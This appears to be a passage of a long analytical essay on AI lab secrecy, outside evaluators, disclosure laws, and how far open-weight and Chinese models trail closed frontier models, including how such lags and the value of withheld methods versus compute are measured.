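Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, pointed out that many AI companies publish in blog posts and technical reports, which the study did not count. A startup may not want to wait for peer review. Ghosh thinks what matters is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them. This makes the study a seriously flawed measure of openness, because a company could release a model with a detailed technical report on its own website and still score zero. The study is also weak evidence of the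 trend at frontier labs, because it leaves out Google and Meta, which are not private startups, and includes many companies that may never have trained a large model.

### Competition, misuse and copyright

Labs give different reasons for secrecy, and each would justify withholding different things. A lab worried about competitors would hide whatever helps rivals build a similar model: the architecture, the data mix, the training settings and the experiments that failed. It would still publish impressive test results, because they attract customers. This matches much of what the leading labs now do. Concern about competitors, unlike concern about misuse, also explains why a lab might withhold research that makes its own products look bad.

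Patents give AI companies little reason to publish. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas told 许 that drug companies can protect published discoveries with patents, while AI companies usually gain little from disclosing their advances. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta said the transformer had become a cautionary tale, because Google patented parts of it but nobody pays Google to use it.

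A lab worried about misuse would mainly withhold weights, which people can alter to remove safeguards, and detailed instructions for dangerous uses such as making weapons. It would have much less reason to hide how much energy it used or which languages were in its data. It could also share sensitive methods privately with vetted researchers, as OpenAI proposed in the GPT-4 report.

Anthropic states a different safety reason, which is that any published improvement helps every developer move faster and so leaves less time to make AI safe, even if no individual paper is dangerous. A lab with this concern would withhold the same things as a lab worried about competition, so readers can't tell from its publications which reason matters more. Its product releases provide some evidence. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google learned most from GPT-3's existence and results, which suggests that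 releasing a strong model can speed up rivals even if its methods are secret. A lab that cared only about slowing progress would therefore delay its products as well as its papers. A lab might answer that it needs the revenue, or needs to be at the frontier to study the most capable models, but then competition is still part of its reason for withholding research.

Copyright gives labs a reason to hide the sources of their data, but not the architecture or the training settings. Meta's first Llama paper, in February 2023, listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source. Authors sued Meta that July and cited the paper. When Meta released Llama 2 later that month, it described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta may have chosen that wording before the lawsuit, but the case shows the risk of naming sources. Wan and colleagues also give lawsuits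 as a reason for secrecy about data, and note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one.

Many open-weight developers publish the architecture in full but say little about the data. The risk of copyright suits would explain this well, although data can also be a trade secret. Fear of liability may affect safety reports too. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing a model's risks could invite lawsuits. They found that only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

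Disclosure is still possible under these pressures. IBM scored all 34 points for how it built its model, and published an estimated cost of $10 million. But the model had 8 billion weights and was far from the frontier, so IBM probably had less to lose. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know what data a model was trained on before they rely on it.

Some critics want universities to do more of the open research instead. *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton, 2026) reports that Andy Konwinski, who helped found both companies, wants academics to publish more openly and not leave for large technology companies. Others doubt that openness is the main issue. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told 许 that both published and secret research could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

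### What outside evaluators may publish

Independent evaluators could fill some of the gap by studying a lab's models from the inside and reporting what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, a company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI planned to let outside groups test models during training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company should not edit evaluators' main findings before publication, and OpenAI took a similar position within days.

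Reuters reported on October 13, 2026, citing two people who knew about the negotiations, that until at least October 5 both labs had privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (summarized in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The labs feared that findings could expose trade secrets and that people working inside one lab could take secrets to another. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators and forbidding evaluators from working at two labs at once. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

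Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms until those firms are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting the power to approve entire reports. The company normally takes out confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are large. Reuters also saw a contract, already in use at some labs, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

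The labs' concern is reasonable, since an evaluator who watches a training run may learn much of the recipe. But a right to approve reports also lets a lab suppress an embarrassing finding and call it a trade secret. OpenAI's arrangement reduces this danger somewhat because readers know that something is missing, but they still have to trust that what OpenAI removed was a trade secret.

### Labs that still publish

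Chinese companies have published some of the most detailed accounts of strong models since GPT-4. In December 2024 DeepSeek released the weights of V3 with a paper that gave the model's size (671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token), its training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time for the full training (about 2.8 million GPU hours). The next month it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and explained how it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. The R1 paper also described two approaches that had failed. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. Moonshot AI described a new method for keeping large training runs stable when it released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025.

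The Transparency Index shows that DeepSeek and the American labs disclose different kinds of information. DeepSeek received 44% of the available points for compute and 75% for basic information about the model, while Anthropic received 0% and 25%. Anthropic scored higher on disclosing risks (60% to DeepSeek's 20%) and on monitoring models after release (57% to 0%). A competing engineer would learn more from DeepSeek's disclosures, and a regulator more from Anthropic's. The overall scores, 46 for Anthropic and about 30 for DeepSeek, don't show this difference.

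Some Chinese companies have also become less open. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models, but when it introduced its largest, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, it withheld the weights and offered the model only through its own services. DeepSeek still releases its main models, but Islam and Zaman found that it has disclosed less about its training data over time. These companies have many of the same reasons for secrecy as American ones, and those reasons may grow stronger as their models earn more money.

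OpenAI disclosed slightly more in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Their model card gave the full architecture and the larger model's training time, 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. But OpenAI did not release the training data or code, and described the data only in general terms. It also kept its strongest models closed, so competitors could study a good modern design but could not assume that those models used it.

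Frontier labs also continue to publish safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, and focused less on problems after release, such as bias. The paper also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, persuasion and copyright. Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps because labs have most of the data on how people use their models.

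### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, and respond to serious incidents. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, summaries of their risk assessments, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

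The law does not require a company to publish its architecture, training settings, data mix or compute. A company may also remove information from the published documents to protect trade secrets, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but does not require them to publish their training methods. A company could comply with both laws and still disclose as little about training as OpenAI did in the GPT-4 report.

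Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

The European Union also requires a public summary of training data, and its regulator could begin imposing penalties in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this to make companies more open about data, but note that the AI Act otherwise requires little public disclosure. Developers must also document their training methods and main design choices and give this documentation to the regulator on request, but the regulator must protect any trade secrets in it.

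## How far rivals trail, and how this is measured

How far rivals trail the leading AI labs depends on which rivals are meant, and people use "the gap" for three different comparisons. The gap between the top closed labs is the time between one lab reaching a level of ability and another reaching it, for example Anthropic and then Google. The gap between closed and open-weight models is the time between a company offering a model only through its own servers and anyone being able to download one as good. The gap between American and Chinese developers compares the best models from each country, open or closed.

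Estimates of the gap between open and closed models often resemble estimates of the gap between the US and China because, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while frontier American models are closed. But the two gaps can differ. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the closed frontier of 93 days earlier, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matched that of 177 days earlier.

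### Looking backward and looking forward

Raschka's figures are backward-looking lags: they give the time since the leaders were where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. If F(t) is the leaders' best score by date t, and G(t) is the followers' best score, then

backward-looking lag = t − s, where s is the date when F first reached G(t)

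forward-looking lag = u − t, where u is the date when G first reaches F(t)

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which reached similar scores on several tests, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on January 20, 2025. That interval was the backward-looking lag of open models as of January 2025. It was also their forward-looking lag as of September 2024, though nobody could have known it then. By January the forward-looking lag was different and again unknown, because OpenAI had since released the full o1 and announced the stronger o3.

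Most published estimates look backward because looking forward requires a forecast. However, a backward-looking lag does not reflect how far the leaders have moved beyond the follower's level. For example, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, looking backward. Looking forward, it projects that Chinese developers would need about 8.6 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April. Mythos did not affect the backward-looking figure because Kimi K3 was far below its level.

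The forecast may have overestimated the lag. In early November, seven months after the Mythos announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. Claude Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview. But the forecast concerned a different index, so this comparison is only a rough check.

The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. A backward-looking lag grows by one day each day until the followers release something better, so an average over many days is longer than the lag on release day.

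### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks go out of date as models approach perfect scores, so comparisons over several years need a common scale. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, item response theory, also lets exam designers compare students who answered different questions. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

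where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best predict all the known scores together. Anthropic uses its own version of the index, on which a model needs slightly less than 130 points to score 50% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3 Opus was a little below that level and scored 50.4%.

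With this approach, unlike a simple average, models do not all have to be given the same tests, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test should count. But a single number can hide that a model has caught up in programming and not in mathematics. The scores are also imprecise. In May 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 156, with a confidence interval from 153 to 164.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on Epoch AI's scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length.

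### The top closed labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer to one another than to open-weight developers. In scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI reached about 156 on February 5, Google on February 19 and Anthropic on April 16. This ten-week spread exaggerates the differences, because Anthropic also released a model on February 5 that scored less than a point below OpenAI's.

By October the leaders had changed, but the gaps were still small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which had been public for less than two months.

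Leads used to be longer. The July issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reports that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for a record length of time. Anthropic took almost a year to match it, with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The three labs have all kept their main training methods secret since 2023, but none has since held a publicly visible lead as long as GPT-4's.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

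In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), with an average score difference of 7 points. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a difference of 8 points since the start of 2026.

The increase is too small to show that open models were falling behind. The earlier confidence interval includes four months, and Epoch AI also changed its method. In October it measured how far apart in time the open and closed frontiers were at each score. In May it took the best open model available on each day of the year and found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better than that model.

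Its standard for catching up was also generous. The team resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. When the team required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The 8-point gap in scores also suggests a longer lag, about seven months at a rate of 14 points a year.

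The gap has varied widely around these averages. DeepSeek-V2 took 14 months to roughly match GPT-4, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126. But in the summer of 2024 the gap briefly disappeared, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier of the index in that period was American. The average is longer than the lag between open and closed models partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open models in those years. The two comparisons also used different rules, and a Chinese model had to come within one point of an American one to count as level.

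The same model's lag can be very different on another index. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and Kimi K3 was especially good at programming.

Open models trail further in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models in October 2026 on a version of the ECI for cyber skills. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

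In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that the gap depends on the length of the task. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations of this kind. CAISI, a testing center of the US government, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber at its release,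 but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Whether the gap is growing or shrinking

Researchers who compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks in 2026 concluded that the gap had been growing since January 2025. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. This produced about 110 measurements. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot download. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 on both kinds of test.

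In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that open developers were catching up faster. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose about four typical benchmarks for each, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time |
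|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The first interval starts in March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The time roughly halves from each era to the next.

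Both findings can be correct, because the time needed to match the first model of an era does not show how far ahead the latest closed model is. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading closed labs released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, but every 51 days in the third. Open developers caught up with Opus 4.5 quickly, but three days after Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158 on the ECI to Kimi's 152.

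The results also depend on whether the original R1 counts as having caught up with o1-preview. It crossed many of the same thresholds on individual tests, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. On the combined score that Cloutier and colleagues used, it was 12 points short, so they measured to the updated version instead, which gives 8.5 months. With the shorter figure, the three intervals would be about 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, a steep fall followed by a slight rise. That would fit the 17-benchmark study fairly well. The third interval is also debatable, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests and went unmatched for six months. Three intervals that depend this much on individual choices can't establish a reliable trend.

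The two analyses disagree less about the size of the present gap. Cloutier and colleagues chose popular tests, many of them public, and their latest figures of 4.8 and six months are close to the other study's four to six months on public benchmarks.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) illustrates how unreliable such trends can be. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the gap between open and closed models had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. But when Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka found a gap of 93 days on another Artificial Analysis index. The lags at release that Raschka calculated also followed no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1,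 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo.

The lag on public tests has mostly been two to six months since mid-2024, with no reliable trend. The lag on private tests is probably longer and may be growing.

### Training to the test and delayed releases

Open models may do worse on private tests because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Developers can create practice tasks that closely resemble a public test without copying its questions. GLM-5.2, for example, came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many programming benchmarks reported by Z.ai, its developer, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it.

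Some of the difference between the gaps measured on private and public tests may have other causes. The private set included all the tests of pure reasoning, so the subjects differed. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have made closed models look better. These problems would make the private gap too large, but training to the test makes the public gap too small, so the true gap may lie between them.

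Release dates cause a different error. The lag between two developers is

lag between releases + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months (218 days) after it finished training the model. DeepSeek-V2 appeared 14 months after that release, so DeepSeek may have been up to 21 months behind OpenAI, minus the time DeepSeek took to release its own finished model. Some people argue that American labs now spend longer on safety testing than Chinese labs do, so the gap between release dates understates the American lead. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are nothing new. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it released Fable 5 to the public 114 days later, a much shorter delay than GPT-4's.

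Restricted releases also make leads harder to date. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, but the company announced the model on April 7 and offered it only to selected users. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic restricted access to give defenders a head start. By late September, they had found that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic's lead is six weeks longer if counted from February instead of April.

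If a lab never releases its best model, outsiders may not be able to measure its lead. Epoch AI calculates ECI scores only for models with enough public test results, and warns that it may therefore underestimate the gap. Open developers can also have unreleased models, but closed labs have more reason to delay release, since they can profit from using a model internally while keeping it from competitors.

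### From months to ability

A constant lag in months can hide a growing difference in what models can do. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. If a follower is L months behind and the time horizon doubles every D months, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

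2^(L/D)

| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 2.7 |

METR found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. A model four months behind would have a horizon of about 12.5 hours, and one eight months behind just under six. Depending on whether public or private tests are right, a follower's time horizon could therefore be about half the leader's or about a fifth of it.

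The slower rate in the table comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which used earlier METR data. It puts open models 4.4 months behind closed models, whose time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. At METR's newer rate, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that time horizons in cybersecurity doubled every 5.7 months and that open models trailed by the same amount, so closed models could handle tasks twice as long.

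These calculations assume steady growth and apply only to the kinds of task tested. A factor of two matters more in some uses than in others. Someone who needs help with one-hour tasks may do equally well with either model and prefer the cheaper one. In AISI's simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, and a full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus.

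### Why GPT-4 is not a clean test of secrecy

OpenAI's leads appear to have shortened after it began withholding its main training methods with GPT-4 in March 2023, but it is hard to believe that secrecy was the cause. DeepMind took seven months to build a better model than GPT-3, whose methods OpenAI had mostly published, and Meta took about two years to come close. After the change, open-weight developers took 14 months to match GPT-4 and between 4.3 and 8.5 months to match o1-preview.

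The effect of secrecy on how far rivals trail is hard to isolate because too much else changed in the same years. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, investors gave competitors far more money for compute and staff. Meta, and later several Chinese companies, released strong models that others could build on. Developers could also train models on the outputs of the closed models that labs were now selling to the public. These changes would tend to help rivals catch up. But the United States also restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, which may have lengthened the US–China gap just as American labs were becoming more secretive.

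The earlier period also lacks good measurements. Epoch AI's data for the ECI start in January 2023, only two months before GPT-4, and the figures for GPT-3 come from different tests and a different standard for what counts as a match. Labs changed course at different times. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020, while Meta still published a detailed paper on Llama 3 in July 2024.

Measured lags cannot show whether the retreat from publication widened the lead. If open models trail by four months today, they might have trailed by one month had the leading labs published everything, or still by four because compute was the real obstacle. A fair test would need similar frontier labs that kept publishing under the same conditions, and there were none.

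## How much a withheld method is worth compared with compute

A lab that doesn't know a competitor's method can sometimes match the competitor's model anyway by spending more on training. Suppose a secret technique lets one lab reach a certain level of performance with a third of the compute it would otherwise need. A rival without the technique needs three times as much compute, or has to wait until it can afford that much. Researchers therefore express the value of a method as a multiplier. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, they then define

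effective compute = multiplier × compute actually used

A secret technique that makes training three times as efficient gives a run of 10²⁵ operations an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds small compute multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and once in a while finds one of about 10.

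A compute multiplier does not measure everything a rival may lack. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, point out that some techniques save time without reducing the number of operations, and that others mainly make training more stable. A lab whose large training runs keep failing can't fix this by buying more chips. Instruction tuning makes a model far more useful without reducing the compute needed for pretraining.

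### The search for "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of the difference in the models' scores came from compute and how much from the companies that built them. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They fitted the equation

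ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses. The period effect captures improvements shared across developers. The developer effect, which is constant for each company, captures its "secret sauce", meaning anything that consistently makes its models better than others trained with the same compute at the same time. The model effect is whatever remains.

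The estimate of β was 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The same number converts the other effects into compute multipliers:

multiplier = 10^(effect / β)

For example, the effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, was 0.69, which gives a multiplier of 7.5. A developer would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score before October 2023.

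Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explained 14 to 18%. In some groups of models from major companies, the developer's share was as high as 34%. Compute, shared progress and the developer together left almost half of the variation in the full sample unexplained.

Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best models from the first and last periods in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. By their figures, GPT-4.5 used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2, so a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency was small by comparison.

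Methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the least compute that produced a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company effects contributing about equally. Microsoft used its compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as they were.

Even after Mertens and colleagues subtracted the company and period effects, a model at the 90th percentile among major developers used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A single company can therefore train two models whose efficiency differs more than 40-fold. Some of this gap may come from specialization, because a model tuned for exam questions will look efficient on an exam. Mertens and colleagues concluded that no firm or country is likely to keep a dominant position in AI without better access to compute.

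### What the study could have missed

The results depend somewhat on the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compute accounted for 75% of frontier performance in the first period and 73% in the last. The shared efficiency gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread between models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had deliberately worked on mathematics.

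The compute figures for closed models are a more serious problem, because they are estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The 5,000-fold increase is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, compute would have grown about 13-fold in the 19 months between the releases of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 was also not at the frontier in 2023, since OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months before it.

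When Mertens and colleagues checked their results without the LifeArchitect.ai figures, the best late model was DeepSeek-V3, which used about 80 times as much compute as Llama 2. Compute still contributed the most, but only about twice as much as shared efficiency gains, compared with four times as much in the main analysis.

The developer effect is also a poor measure of secrets. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text from larger models, and described the approach in public papers. Since the study counted only the compute for the small models, part of Microsoft's apparent efficiency may be compute that went into the larger ones. For the labs that keep their methods secret, the estimates are too imprecise to be much use. OpenAI's coefficient implies a multiplier of about 10, but its standard error is so large that OpenAI may have had no advantage over small developers.

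A constant company effect also can't properly capture a newly discovered secret technique. If a lab discovers a valuable technique in 2024, only its later models benefit, but the regression spreads part of the gain over all the company's models and assigns the rest to the model effects, as Mertens and colleagues acknowledge. If rivals then learn the technique, the gain looks like shared progress.

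Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, out of their main analysis because they had no data on the compute these models use while reasoning. The analysis therefore omits the most valuable known secret of the period, the method behind these models. When the researchers included them, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the early reasoning models' advantage on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute.

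Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a related problem with earlier research. Labs with better methods may also choose to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The developer effects remove permanent differences between companies, but they don't correct for a lab finding a good method and then immediately spending more on training.

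Even if the 88% were exactly right, secrets could still matter a great deal between close competitors. Compute explains most of the difference between a 2023 model and a 2025 model because developers used much more of it in 2025, but it can't explain a difference between two labs that train with the same amount at the same time.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some methods are worth more to labs with more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months from 2012 to 2023, a total gain of about 22,000-fold. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without individual improvements. They found that most of the changes to the transformer since 2017 were worth less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying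 the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, gave a factor of 21.7, but using them all together gave 7.9.

They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute to reach modest performance, but only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets gave an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. The other gain that grew with scale came from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" research, which corrected how developers divided compute between model size and training data. This was worth a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements together were worth a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The two gains that grew with scale made up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

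These numbers rest on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the budgets of 2023 were about 100,000 times larger than those of the LSTM experiments. But smaller studies point in the same direction. Josephson and colleagues tested three well-known techniques on a reduced copy of GPT-2 and found that the techniques were together worth a factor of 3.5. The published estimates for the transformer at large scale were 10 to 50.

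If this pattern holds, a follower with little compute gains less from reading a paper than a competitor with plenty of compute does. The follower may also have trouble finding such methods itself, because they can look useless in small experiments. Methods that look good only in small experiments are common too. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

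The evidence that discovery requires a lot of compute is weaker. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The transformer was among those that needed little compute. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, not the failed attempts or the later tests at scale, and had no data on what closed labs had discovered.

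Both findings make sense if inventing a method takes little compute and proving that it works in a huge model takes a lot. Researchers have published thousands of possible improvements, and a follower doesn't have enough compute to test them all at full size. A reliable list of the ones a leading lab uses would help it greatly. The Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 papers provided such a list, but the GPT-4 report did not.

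Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. As evidence, he notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though researchers run few experiments at full scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers have.

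Secrecy may be least effective against the rivals with the most compute, who would gain most from the secret. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that methods whose advantage grows with compute also become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. A lab with as much compute as the leader might soon find such a method without help.

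Much of what a lab withholds may be data, not algorithms. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models with public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data was worth a factor of 12, and better recipes a factor of 3.7. This gives open-weight developers a reason besides copyright to say little about their data. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, and they did not test synthetic data or the private collections that labs now buy. A rival that learns how a lab made its dataset also has to build its own.

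### What insiders know

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers labs' algorithmic secrets very valuable. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, takes nearly the opposite view. Shlegeris estimated that an outside safety researcher would gain about as much from seeing a frontier company's private information as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. Employees Shlegeris asked gave similar estimates.

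Shlegeris considers algorithms and architecture the least important part of this advantage, behind knowing how companies do safety training and what unreleased models can do. The main evidence that labs lack "that much secret sauce" is that open-weight models are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data.

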